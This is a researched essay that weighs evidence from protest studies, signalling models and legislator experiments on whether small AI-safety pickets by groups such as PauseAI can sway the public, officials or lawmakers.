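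Chenoweth and Stephan measured a nonviolent campaign's size by the number of people at its largest single event, usually a mass demonstration. If 1 percent of a country marched each month for ten months, the campaign would count as 1 percent, even if different people came every time. The measure also leaves out sympathisers who stayed at home, and Chenoweth thinks they usually far outnumbered the people in the streets. So a campaign that reached 3.5 percent was probably popular with a much larger part of the country.

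Chenoweth announced the 3.5% figure in a talk in 2013. No campaign in the data had failed after reaching it, and Transcend's *The ‘3.5% Rule’* names three that succeeded: the People Power movement in the Philippines, the Singing Revolution in Estonia and the Rose Revolution in Georgia. A crowd that large can halt an economy. It can also convince officials that the government is finished, and some then change sides.

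### Exceptions and problems with the data

A threshold found in this way depends heavily on which campaigns are in the sample, because a single failed campaign above the threshold would disprove it. Chenoweth's later paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), reports such a case in Bahrain, where the uprising of 2011 to 2014 appears to have failed decisively although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak.

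Critics sometimes also cite Brunei, but its 1962 revolt was armed, so it counts only against the broader claim that no campaign of any kind fails at that size. Bahrain and Brunei were both small monarchies with a powerful foreign ally, Saudi Arabia and Britain respectively, so protesters could win over much of the country and still lose to foreign troops.

The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* cites Hong Kong, where about two million of some seven million people eventually joined the pro-democracy protests but did not get democracy. The government did withdraw the extradition bill that had started the protests, so a campaign can fail at its largest aim and still change policy.

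Even without these exceptions, a perfect record over a small number of cases would be weak evidence of a law. If twenty campaigns passed 3.5 percent and each had a 14 percent chance of failing, all twenty would still win about one time in twenty.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from the crowds. People are more willing to join a revolution when the government already looks weak, so a huge crowd may partly be a sign that the government was about to fall anyway. Chenoweth accepts that momentum, organisation and leadership often come before mass turnout and probably matter as much. None of the campaigns in the data was aiming for 3.5 percent. A group that sets out to reach that target without the organising that earlier movements needed may achieve less with the same number of people. PBS (2023) adds that technology and social media have made it much easier to assemble such a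 crowd than it was 50 or 100 years ago.

Other critics dispute which campaigns belong in the data. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, Anisin (2020) added nineteenth-century campaigns and some twentieth-century ones that earlier researchers had left out, and found that 48 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, a little lower than Chenoweth and Stephan's 53 percent. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, a reply to Anisin, accepts that the article raises valuable points. But the dispute is mainly about whether nonviolence works better than violence, so it matters less for a movement that has already ruled out violence.

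### What the figure means for AI protests

In the United States, which has about 340 million people, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million. In Britain, which has about 69 million, it is 2.4 million, or about 8,000 times the size of the London march of February 2026. The San Francisco march that July probably drew fewer than 500 people, so the American figure is probably more than 24,000 times larger. PauseAI UK has reportedly been doubling in size every seven months. If that continued, it would grow from 300 people to 2.4 million in about seven and a half years. The nationwide No Kings protests against Donald Trump in October 2025 drew nearly seven million people, which was still only about 2 percent of the population.

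AI protests could still succeed, because the claim covers only campaigns above 3.5 percent. Below that figure, some campaigns failed and others won, and Chenoweth points out that most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached it.

AI protesters also want something different from what the campaigns in the data wanted. A dictator who gives in to a revolution loses power and perhaps his life, while a minister who agrees to regulate an industry usually keeps the job, so less pressure might be enough. But a crowd can be less impressive in a democracy. Under a dictatorship, a mass protest may be the first proof that millions of people are unhappy. An elected government can learn from polls and election results what the other 96.5 percent think, and it can stay in office if they disagree with the marchers.

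Chenoweth has warned that the 3.5 percent finding may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals. Climate activists have often ignored this warning. Matthews, a member of Extinction Rebellion, found that the group treated 3.5 percent as a guarantee of success in democracies, although the research was mainly about autocracies and occupying armies. He thinks this led the group to concentrate on mass disruption in capital cities when other strategies might have worked better. Stop AI risks making the same mistake.

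Campaigns against particular projects show how much smaller the requirement can be. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) summarises a study by Temper and colleagues of several hundred movements resisting fossil fuel projects around the world. Of the projects they opposed:

- 28 percent of coal mines and power plants ended in cancellation or delay;
- 26 percent of fracking projects ended in cancellation;
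- 39 percent of pipelines stopped, paused or lost key investors.

Opponents of oil and gas extraction got what they demanded in 18 percent of cases. Success rates like this don't show how many of the projects would have collapsed anyway, since companies also abandon coal plants and pipelines for commercial reasons. They also don't separate lawful gatherings from blockades or lawsuits. Still, people fighting one pipeline don't need 3.5 percent of the country to join them, because they only have to make that pipeline too expensive or troublesome. The closest equivalent for AI is a local fight over a data centre. Protesters who demand that every company stop training larger models don't have such an easy target.

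### Fourteen waves of protest in the United States

Gethin and Pons (2024) provide better evidence about protest in a democracy in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*. They started with a database of almost every American protest from January 2017 to May 2022, about 110,000 events. They then looked for sudden jumps in protest on a topic and found 14 such waves, including ones about gun control, immigration, racism and the environment. Most researchers instead choose a famous protest and look for its effects, which makes them more likely to find successes.

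An earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), describes three ways of looking for an effect. The simplest compares the whole country just before and just after a wave of protests began. This can mislead if an event set off the protests, because people may have been reacting to the event. The second therefore makes the same comparison using only marches that organisers had planned months ahead, such as the Women's Marches and the Climate Strike of 2019. The third compares counties with and without protests over time, as Klein Teeselink and Melios did. The county comparison deals best with outside events but, like the rainfall method, misses any effect that spreads evenly through national news. The comparison of planned marches can pick up such an effect.

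Tweets and Google searches about an issue jumped on the day a wave of protests began and returned to normal within about two weeks. The local increase in tweets shrank by about three-quarters once Gethin and Pons allowed for how Democratic, Black and highly educated each county was, so some of it had more to do with the kind of county that holds protests. Planned marches did not lead more people to name the issue as one of the country's most important problems. Such a brief rise in attention is discouraging for a picket meant to remind people of something they already believe.

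Gethin and Pons found that the protests hardly changed opinions. They used a survey of nearly 500,000 people, with interviews every day for a year and a half, and a large annual survey. In the county comparison, they could rule out an average shift of more than one percentage point in people's views on the protesters' issues. They found no consistent change in whether people meant to vote or would consider voting for Trump. In the revised version, they also examine election results and the policies that politicians proposed and adopted, and again find minimal effects.

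The protests after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 were the exception. Liberal views on race rose by about 4 percentage points nationwide, and the share of people willing to vote for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points. The effects in counties that had protests were smaller and less certain. In the earlier version of their paper, Gethin and Pons could not rule out that the killing itself and news coverage of it had changed people's minds. In the revised version, they more confidently credit the protests with increasing both support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues.

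### Whether the George Floyd protests were simply larger

Gethin and Pons reject the explanation that only the Floyd protests changed opinion because only they were large enough. Larger protests in their data had no such effect. They count at least 4.2 million people at the Women's March of January 2017 and 3.2 million in the March for Our Lives, a gun control protest, compared with 2 million in the first two weeks of the Floyd protests.

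The comparison is not decisive, because more than half of the events in the database have no attendance figure, and Gethin and Pons counted those as zero. Other estimates put participation in the Floyd protests at 15 to 26 million, which would make them by far the largest of the 14 waves. Protests may therefore still shift opinion only above a very high turnout. But the Women's March brought out about 1.3 percent of the population in a single day without shifting opinion, so a turnout of a few million is not enough by itself.

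This is in one way worse for AI groups than a threshold would be, because even a thousandfold increase in PauseAI's turnout might not change public opinion. At least 430,000 people joined the Climate Strike, more than a thousand times as many as marched in London in February 2026, and it had no consistent effect on opinion either. A picket's small size is probably not the main reason it fails to change the public's mind.

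Gethin and Pons suggest in the revised version that disruptive, rule-breaking protest has more impact than orderly demonstrations. If they are right, lawful pickets are the less effective kind of protest. But they base this on one movement, which also differed from the others in what started it and how intensely the media covered it. Gethin and Pons also found that protests generally don't cause a political backlash unless they become violent, which is some reassurance for organisers of peaceful pickets.

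### Why the rainfall studies found more

These results seem to conflict with the rainfall studies, especially on the Women's March, which Larreboure and González credited with large gains for women candidates in 2018. This is partly because the researchers measured different things. Someone can vote for a woman without changing party or answering a survey question about gender equality differently.

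Most of Gethin and Pons's measurements cover weeks or months, while the Tea Party's gains came a year and a half after its rallies. This gap in timing explains at most part of why the results differ. Gethin and Pons followed opinions for three years after four of the protest waves, including the first Women's March, and still found no difference of more than one point between counties with and without protests.

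The Tea Party rallies also left behind local groups, while many of the protests since 2017 spread quickly through social media and had no stable leadership. Both sets of findings make sense if protests seldom change minds by themselves but can build organisations that later do. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026) similarly concludes that mobilisation changes policy when people sustain it, root it in organisations and combine it with lobbying. If so, the number of people who stay involved afterwards matters more than the number who attend.

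### Small and repeated local protests

Hardly anyone has studied protests the size of an AI picket. A critic commenting on *Protest movements*, a research review by the group Social Change Lab, complained that the group was not interested in the effects of a median protest. Gethin and Pons left out about 16 percent of the events in their database, mostly isolated protests about local issues, because these were too varied to classify.

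Some of the 14 waves nevertheless consisted mainly of small gatherings. Dividing the recorded participants by the number of protests gives rough average sizes, but these are too low because some attendance figures are missing. Doubling them would probably be more realistic.

| Wave | Protests in first two weeks | Recorded participants | Average per protest | Consistent change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
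| Women's March, January 2017 | 686 | 4,208,710 | 6,135 | No |
| March for Our Lives, 2018 | 5,395 | 3,202,686 | 594 | No |
| George Floyd, 2020 | 5,392 | 1,974,568 | 366 | Yes |
| Impeachment of Trump, 2019 | 644 | 86,762 | 135 | No |
| Women's March, October 2020 | 428 | 25,558 | 60 | No |
| Possible war with Iran, 2020 | 485 | 12,456 | 26 | No |

The Iran protests of January 2020 are the closest example in the data to a national day of pickets. Online interest in the subject rose sharply, but the threat of war would have caused that anyway. Views on Iran changed no more in counties with protests than in similar counties without them. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a few dozen people on a street corner change local opinion, and it suggests that they don't. However, it comes from a single wave of protests about a subject that was already leading the news, and a protest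 about something people have barely heard of might do more.

Repetition could make up for small numbers, as Trazzi believes. Fridays for Future, the movement of school pupils who skipped classes to demand action on climate change, offers a test because its supporters protested repeatedly in the same towns. Gethin and Pons cite two studies of it. They list one, by Waldinger and colleagues, among those that found protests helping the party closest to the movement, and the other, António Valentim's *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, among those that found a backlash in some groups of voters. Both could be right, since a protest can win over some voters and annoy others. Waldinger and colleagues were also interested in whether pupils passed their views on to their parents, but adults who picket an AI company can't rely on that kind of influence at home.

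The Women's March is a less encouraging example. Its organisers repeated it in 2018 and twice in 2020, and recorded turnout fell from 4.2 million at the first march to 2.3 million, 350,000 and finally under 26,000. None of the marches had a consistent effect on opinion. The last one took place during the Covid pandemic, which may have reduced turnout, but turnout had already fallen steeply.

A study of American universities in the 1980s comes closer to the situation of AI protesters, because each protest targeted a single institution and demanded a decision it could make. Students who wanted their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa built imitation shantytowns on campus. Matthews describes research by Sarah Soule, who found that colleges with shantytowns sold these investments more slowly than colleges without them. Students on other campuses copied the tactic anyway,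 because it got into the news and had an immediate impact on campus, and they assumed it was working.

Soule's finding doesn't prove that the shantytowns delayed anything, since students may have built them mainly where the administration was already refusing to act. A shantytown is also more disruptive than a picket. Still, the finding is a useful warning to AI groups that judge a protest by its press coverage, because a tactic can attract coverage for years without bringing the decision any closer.

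### Thirty people and 378 votes

It is tempting to get around the lack of evidence by borrowing the Tea Party study's estimate of about 12.6 votes per protester. Thirty protesters would then be worth

30 × 12.6 = 378 votes.

This isn't valid, because nobody observed a Tea Party rally shrinking to thirty people. Even if it were, the study's margin of error would give a range from 120 to 630. The national totals in BSI Economics' *Do protests influence politicians?* imply roughly 900 to 1,600 people at each site. Even with Madestam and colleagues' lower average, the study in effect compares a crowd of about 800 with one of about 400. Very different assumptions about smaller crowds fit that comparison equally well, as these invented examples show.

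| Assumed effect of a protest | Votes from 400 people | Votes from 815 people | Difference | Votes from 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 votes per person at any size | 5,040 | 10,269 | 5,229 | 378 |
| Nothing for the first 200 people, then 12.6 votes for each extra person | 2,520 | 7,749 | 5,229 | 0 |
| 500 votes for holding a protest at all, plus 12.6 per person | 5,540 | 10,769 | 5,229 | 878 |

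The rainfall study can detect only the difference between the effects of the larger and smaller crowds. That difference is the same in every row, so the Tea Party data can't show which row is right. The second row would be right if reporters and neighbours ignored small crowds, and the third if a protest was news whatever its size.

The calculation also assumes that every protester has the same effect. Much of the 12.6 votes probably came from the work of the local groups that Tea Party supporters joined after the rallies. Someone who attends an AI picket and never hears from the organisers again would add far less, but someone who goes on to found a branch could add more.

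Gethin and Pons's results don't rule out an effect of 378 changed minds. In a city of 800,000 people, such as San Francisco, that would be about a twentieth of one percentage point, and their surveys could rule out only shifts of more than one point. A shift that small would matter in an election only if the result was extremely close.

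## What a small crowd tells the people it is aimed at

A protest can have an effect without changing public opinion. An official who walks past thirty protesters may learn something from them and act on it. How much the official can learn depends on who came, what they gave up or risked to be there, and how many people the official expected to see.

### Why turnout can be informative

The best-known mathematical model of what leaders learn from protests is in the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). She assumes that each member of the public has some private information that would help a leader choose between two policies. Protesting takes time and effort, and people who stay at home benefit just as much if the protest succeeds. The leader can't see this information but can count the protesters.

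Some protesters would come whatever they knew, because they badly want the policy to change and hope to push the leader into it. Lohmann calls them extremists, meaning that they feel strongly, not that they are violent. People who hardly mind which policy wins stay at home. The rest, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, protest only if their information gives them a reason to, so the leader can learn only from their turnout. The leader therefore estimates how many extremists are in the crowd, subtracts them, and changes policy if enough people remain.

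This counts against a group whose pickets draw the same people every month. If an official believes 25 of the 30 people outside would have come regardless, the protest carries about as much weight as five people. Newcomers count for more, provided the official can tell they are new.

*Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) examines how the burden of protesting affects who turns out. People who would find it very burdensome never come, people who enjoy it always come, and only those in between decide based on their information. A burden can therefore make a protest more credible, particularly when the official and the protesters want different things. By this reasoning, a picket in the rain is more informative per person than a march with a brass band.

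Their model also includes a vicious circle that may describe AI pickets fairly well. When regular activists dominate a crowd, officials have little reason to react to its size. People who would come only if their presence might make a difference then stay away, so the regulars dominate even more. Opponents can make this worse by claiming that the protesters had other motives. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention Donald Trump's claim that protesters against Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination had been paid. The passers-by who suspected PauseAI's British volunteers of working for Elon Musk discounted them in the same way.

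### Thirty people and three thousand

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that concern about AI is widespread. A small group calls a picket, without trying to attract a mass crowd, and thirty people come. The official reckons that the group would manage this with probability 0.9 if concern were widespread and 0.6 if it were not, since thirty people in a big city will turn out for almost anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

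(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27 percent.

Now suppose that a different group calls a march and 3,000 people come. The official thinks this would happen with probability 0.5 if concern were widespread, but only 0.02 if it were not:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.10 / 0.116 ≈ 86 percent.

The larger crowd is better evidence because it would rarely gather unless many people were worried. A crowd that size is 25 times as likely if concern is widespread as if it isn't, while the picket is only 1.5 times as likely. Thirty people could also be strong evidence in a village where protests never happen.

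The effect of a rise from 20 to 27 percent depends on what the official has to decide. An official who would ask for a briefing at 25 percent will now ask for one, but one who would support a pause at 80 percent still won't support it. Small protests are therefore more likely to prompt decisions that require little of an official.

### When a small turnout is bad news

The thirty people would have made a worse impression if the organisers had called for a mass march. Suppose the same figures describe a single open call. If concern is widespread, the chance of at least thirty people is 0.9 and the chance of at least 3,000 is 0.5, so the chance of a crowd in between is 0.4. If concern isn't widespread, the chance of a crowd in between is 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58. A disappointing crowd is now more likely if few people care, so it lowers the official's estimate from 20 to about 15 percent, which is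 worse for the organisers than if they had called nothing.

An official should compare turnout with what the organisers could reasonably expect. The five people outside Microsoft in May 2023 belonged to a group that was only weeks old, and nobody had reason to expect more. The two dozen outside OpenAI in October 2026 had answered a well-organised national call, so their turnout was a worse sign for the organisers even though the crowd was larger. Organisers who advertise a protest as the biggest ever may attract reporters, but they also raise the turnout they need.

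In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995), a policymaker learns from the people who stay home as well as from those who protest. An official who knows from polls that many Americans want a pause, but sees few of them give up an afternoon for it, may conclude that they don't feel strongly. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) points out that survey respondents have nothing at stake in whether their answers are accurate, which makes action that requires some sacrifice better evidence than a poll.

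But people also stay at home because they expect everyone else to. Lohmann illustrates this with ten people who will all benefit if at least three of them protest. Each faces a private burden in protesting, which could be anything from nothing to the full value of winning, and comes only if the chance of making the difference justifies it. Three patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves, and which one occurs depends only on what the ten expect of one another. In the first, nobody comes. In the second, each person comes with a probability of 3.6 percent, and in the third, with a probability of 28 percent. These figures mean the protest succeeds less than half a percent of the time in the second pattern and about 57 percent of the time in the third.

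East Germany had no mass demonstrations between 1953 and 1989, and then more than 300,000 people marched in Leipzig on a single Monday. The earlier lack of protest was poor evidence that East Germans were content. This example gives AI protesters only limited support, because the East German government had violently suppressed the 1953 revolt, whereas Americans usually risk only their time by joining a lawful picket.

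### Who the thirty are

Ordinary protesters know how worried they are, but they don't usually have private knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone. In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) shows that if each citizen's information is too imprecise, a policymaker can't learn the truth from a protest, however many informed citizens there are. Even a huge march might therefore show only that many people are afraid. In laboratory and online experiments reported in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini found that sharing information in groups beforehand affected people's decisions to protest and led to better choices by the policymaker.

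A picket by thirty former employees of an AI company can be much stronger evidence of a problem there than a picket by thirty outsiders. To use invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company is hiding a serious safety problem. Former staff know things that outsiders don't, and picketing an old employer could hurt their careers, so the official might put the chance of such a picket at 30 percent if there is a problem and only 3 percent if there isn't. Seeing the picket would then raise the official's estimate to 71 percent.

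The official would still have to ask why these people left. Anyone who resigned because they think nobody should build advanced AI would probably picket any of the leading companies, and so counts as an extremist in Lohmann's sense. Former staff who were optimistic about the company until recently would be more convincing. Outside experts fall somewhere in between, since they understand the technology but don't know what the company has found privately. An official can also consult experts without waiting for them to picket.

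Thirty constituents can interest a legislator with a small majority even if they know nothing about AI. But the legislator has to know that they live in the district, and can't tell that from a sign about human extinction.

### Tilly's four displays

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters influence people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens, united ones agree on what they want, and committed ones accept hardship and look as if they will keep going. Thirty people can display all of these except numbers, so their influence depends largely on how much the other three can achieve without a large crowd.

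In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave tested Tilly's idea on 269 Belgian national and regional politicians, including 12 ministers. Researchers visited them in their offices in spring 2015 and showed each two invented television news reports, about a minute long, on a march for clearer and more humane asylum rules. The demand stayed the same, but the four displays varied at random. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 10, how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers, and how likely they were to act, for example by asking a question in parliament.

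The table shows how many points the stronger version of each display added. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant.

| Display | Weaker version | Stronger version | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, arrests | Calm march, no incidents | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Unity | Some marchers wanted asylum reform, others peace in Syria | One clear demand | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
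| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, another planned | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Each effect was small. With all four displays at full strength, average agreement rose from 5.3 to 6.4. The politicians' existing views mattered much more. On the importance scale, the predicted rating was 9.4 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 3.0 for the least. Picketers may therefore gain more by choosing a sympathetic politician than by improving the picket. However, Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that a better display moved hostile politicians less than friendly ones. They also suspected that protests about newer issues would have more effect, because politicians already had firm views on asylum.

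The finding about unity is the most useful one for a small group. A single clear demand did nearly as much as a tenfold increase in the crowd, and thirty people can agree on one more easily than 3,000 can. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of American protest and congressional attention, offers some support for this. It argues that focused messages are more likely to affect policy. Coalitions may therefore have a drawback. The London march of February 2026 grew partly by bringing in people with other worries about AI, and an MP watching it might have struggled to say what the marchers wanted.

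The result for crowd size is harder to apply to small pickets. Even the smaller march had 500 people, and the reports changed both the size of the march and how turnout compared with expectations, so the politicians may have been reacting partly to a disappointing turnout. We can't extrapolate from this to how many points a picket of thirty would lose.

### Ten protesters or five hundred

A second Belgian experiment included a protest much closer in size to an AI picket. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a protest about affordable housing in their own municipality, with either ten or 500 protesters. Each politician then rated how likely they were to respond in various ways, on a scale up to 7.

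The larger crowd made no clear difference to whether politicians would listen to the protesters (a gain of 0.06 points) or offer to meet them (0.04). It made them somewhat more likely to raise the issue within their party (0.20) and less likely to ignore the protest (by 0.18), but also more inclined to send the police. The protesters' behaviour affected willingness to listen and meet more than the size of the crowd did. Politicians were more willing to listen (by 0.38 points) and to meet (by 0.20) when protesters chanted peacefully than when some of them squatted in an empty house.

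Leuschner also asked the politicians what share of the protesters were probably their own voters. The average guess was 29 percent. It was 8 points higher for peaceful protests but only about 2 points higher for large ones, and that 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

This result is encouraging for a polite protest of ten people outside a town hall, but it is less clear what it means for one outside a national parliament. The politicians in the experiment had already read about the protest, whereas in practice they would have to notice it first, and a crowd of 500 is much harder to miss. Councillors also know they are supposed to listen to residents, so some may have given the answer that sounded best. Finally, the councillors had power over housing, while few legislators could do much about AI alone.

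Some politicians do not regard protest as useful information. *Asymmetric Responsiveness* (Leuschner 2024) reports an experiment with 1,124 Swedish local politicians that varied who was protesting about school budgets and what they wanted. Politicians responded better to protesters whose policy views they shared, and this preference was stronger on the left. Those who thought protests were no use for making political decisions, mostly from the centre-right Moderate Party, were the least responsive. The results were too uncertain to show whether politicians responded better to protesters who resembled them in age, gender or migration background.

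### The same test on the public

In *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), Wouters repeated the television experiment with ordinary citizens, using the asylum march in Belgium and a Black Lives Matter protest in the United States. He added diversity to Tilly's four displays because people may find it easier to support a crowd that includes somebody like them. A crowd of similar people can look self-interested. Peter Levine, in *The value of diversity and discussion within social movements*, reports that diversity improved onlookers' reactions. Diversity had no significant effect in the experiment on Belgian politicians, so a mixed crowd may win over passers-by more easily than legislators.

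Kutlaca, Radke and Becker found something similar in experiments with Americans and Germans about protests over issues such as racism and sexism. Observers from advantaged groups identified more with the cause when members of those groups were among the protesters. An AI company's engineers might take more notice of other engineers than of students, though nobody in these experiments worked for the organisation being protested against.

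### Whether commitment can replace numbers

Commitment had the weakest effect of Tilly's displays in the Belgian experiment. It clearly did only one thing, which was to make politicians more willing to mention the protest to colleagues. But the committed marchers had only promised to come back the following week, so the experiment can't show how politicians would react to a month-long hunger strike or a vigil that lasts for years.

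In the worked example, if four pickets each drew a different thirty people, and each was independent evidence, the official's estimate would climb from 20 to about 56 percent. If the same thirty came every time, the official would learn almost nothing more from the last three pickets about how widespread concern was. The official would instead learn that these thirty were not going away, which could matter to someone who has to deal with them every week.

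A hunger strike is an extreme case. Few people would go without food for 30 days for a cause they didn't believe in, so Guido Reichstadter's fast outside Anthropic was excellent evidence that he was sincere, but poor evidence that others agreed with him. A large country will contain someone willing to fast for almost any cause, whether 1 percent of the population supports it or 40 percent. In Lohmann's model, the leader should subtract a hunger striker from the crowd before anyone else. Reichstadter's earlier fast over climate change makes his sincerity even harder to doubt, but also suggests that he fasts more readily than most people.

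Sincerity doesn't make a belief true. But a fast can still lead an onlooker to the truth indirectly, if they wonder what could drive someone to do it, read about the subject, and are persuaded by what they read. This is most likely to work on someone who has never looked into the subject, such as a new legislator or a junior employee.

### What a company and a legislator need to know

Executives at the leading AI companies have little to learn from a picket about the dangers of AI, which some of them already discuss in public. They would want to know if their best engineers were about to leave, if customers were turning away, or if governments were preparing to act. They learn almost nothing about any of these from thirty strangers on the pavement or from a hunger striker's sincerity. If the picketers were thirty current employees, executives would learn a good deal about whether engineers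 might leave. Even without such a protest, managers might learn something from how many of their staff stop to talk to the picketers, which makes the staff a more promising audience than the chief executive.

A legislator usually knows less about AI and so has more to find out. Two of the things to find out are whether local voters care enough about a pause to let it decide their vote, and whether the people who fear disaster have good reasons. Anonymous picketers provide weak evidence on the first question and hardly any on the second. Thirty people who give their addresses in the district and bring a former safety researcher to answer questions could help with both.

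## Effects on legislators' attention and votes

A legislator who has learned something from a protest can respond in ways that take more or less effort. The easiest is to talk about the issue in a speech, an online post or a question to a minister, which one member can do in minutes without promising anything. A hearing, at which a committee questions witnesses, needs a willing chair. A bill needs a sponsor and, to become law, a majority vote, which may require some members to defy their party. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* (2012), counted 10,556 questions to ministers in the Belgian parliament from 1993 to 2000, but only 1,198 new laws.

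Most researchers in this field measure attention, or how often legislators address a subject, whichever side they take. Most also count protests rather than protesters. These counts are the nearest thing to evidence on small protests, because a crowd of thirty adds as much as a crowd of thirty thousand. But they usually come from newspapers, which miss many small gatherings.

### What British MPs said after local protests

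The most precise evidence on what legislators say comes from Britain. Researchers took the protests listed on the website of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, and matched them by date and constituency to the tweets and parliamentary speeches of 553 MPs between the general elections of June 2017 and December 2019. They compared each MP with that MP's own average and with other MPs in the same week, so the result can't be due to some constituencies always being greener than others, or to a climate summit that set every MP talking. They counted protests regardless of attendance, so a dozen pupils outside a town hall counted the same as a march.

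On the day of a local protest, an MP sent about 0.21 more tweets about climate change than expected, or roughly one extra tweet for every five protests. The effect shrank over the following days. It also appeared in an analysis of only the first protest in each constituency, and there was no clear sign that it grew as protests accumulated.

Local protests made no detectable difference in the House of Commons, either over the following week or on the next day Parliament sat. Two debates on environmental petitions in October 2019 gave every MP an obvious opportunity to mention the subject. MPs who had seen both recent and repeated protests in their constituencies were somewhat more likely to speak, but the difference could have been due to chance.

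This is discouraging because the researchers had chosen a case in which they expected to find an effect. All the main British parties supported action on climate change, so an MP risked little by agreeing with the pupils. Brexit may have left little time for anything else, and MPs may be more careful in Parliament than online. In Germany, legislators with more Fridays for Future protests in their districts did engage more with climate policy in debates, according to research by Schürmann summarised in Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*. (The organisation funds climate protest, so it has an interest in the answer.)

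Comparing constituencies also misses any effect on Parliament as a whole. MPs sent 5.9 climate tweets a day in 2017 and 2018, and 33.9 a day in 2019, when the protests took off. Daily mentions of climate in their speeches rose from 1.0 to 3.6. In spring 2019, Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, referred to an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism" when he asked MPs to declare a climate emergency, and they passed his motion. The movement had grown out of one schoolgirl's sit-in outside the Swedish parliament, but Corbyn was responding to a national wave of protest.

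### Demonstrations in Belgium

Unusually, Walgrave and Vliegenthart measured both the number of protests and their size. They collected records of 3,839 demonstrations from police archives and two newspapers, grouped them into 25 issues, and checked whether parliamentary questions, cabinet decisions and laws on an issue became more common afterwards. They controlled for how much attention each issue was already getting.

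Each additional demonstration on an issue raised the number of times the cabinet dealt with it the following week by 0.7 percent. This effect is very small. An average issue came up in cabinet about twice every three weeks, so it would take some 215 demonstrations to add one item directly. The average issue had only 154 demonstrations in the eight years.

Legislation, however, increased with the size of demonstrations, and their number made no difference. When the average demonstration on an issue grew by 1,000 people, legislation on that issue rose by 0.9 percent over the next three months. If the relationship held for small changes, thirty more people per demonstration would raise legislation by about 0.03 percent. Even the 0.9 percent figure is uncertain, because it passes the usual test of statistical significance only because Walgrave and Vliegenthart looked for effects in one direction.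 They concluded that movements seeking legislation need large crowds rather than many small events.

The result for parliamentary questions is more encouraging. Demonstrations in general had no clear effect on them, but an extra demonstration on the environment, defence, development aid, transport or energy raised the number of questions on that issue by an estimated 12.6 percent. The environment came up in about one question a week, so this would mean one extra question for every eight demonstrations. Walgrave and Vliegenthart had expected these issues to differ because the movements behind them had few members, little money and no seats on the official bodies that advised ministers, so protest was their main way of getting noticed. AI campaigners are in a similar position, though they also lobby.

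None of this is direct evidence about pickets. Walgrave and Vliegenthart counted a gathering only if people marched from one place to another, which excluded people who stood outside a building. The demonstrations they counted drew 1,051 people on average, and even the smaller ones, which appeared only in police records, averaged 566.

### Hearings, laws and votes in the US Congress

American researchers have more often studied what happens after legislators start paying attention. In *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, Olzak and Soule (2009) examined environmental protests, hearings and laws from 1961 to 1990. Protests had no direct effect on whether Congress passed environmental laws. Hearings became more frequent after what they call institutional activities, a term that in this field covers things like lobbying, lawsuits and letter-writing. Climate Emergency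 Fund overstates the effect of street protest when it cites the paper as evidence that protests led to more hearings.

In *The War at Home* (2002), McAdam and Su compared protests against the Vietnam War, as reported in the New York Times, with roll-call votes in Congress from 1965 to 1973. They recorded the number of protests, their size and how extreme they were. Large demonstrations seemed to make Congress vote on the war more often, but made the outcomes less favourable to peace. Protests with violence or property damage had the opposite pattern, with fewer votes but more of them for peace.

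This suggests that legislators' attention isn't always progress. Demonstrations may have pushed the war to a vote before its opponents had a majority, but McAdam and Su's figures can't confirm this. The figures also don't prove that the protests caused either change, because events in Vietnam affected both protesters and Congress, and McAdam and Su could account for those events only imperfectly.

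Who protests may also matter. In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, Gause (2020) linked protests on civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties to House votes from 1991 to 1996. Members were more likely to vote for what protesters wanted than for what non-protesters wanted. They gave the most support to protesters from ethnic minorities, low-income groups and grassroots organisations. Gause argues that protesting is harder for people with little money or free time, so legislators can infer that those who do it care a great deal. In her book *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, she found that a member's party, race and risk of losing the seat changed the strength of this response but seldom its direction.

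If Gause is right, thirty cleaners who lose a day's pay to attend a picket should impress a legislator more than thirty well-paid professionals with flexible hours. But she studied protests reported in the New York Times, and legislators in districts with many protests may already have been sympathetic.

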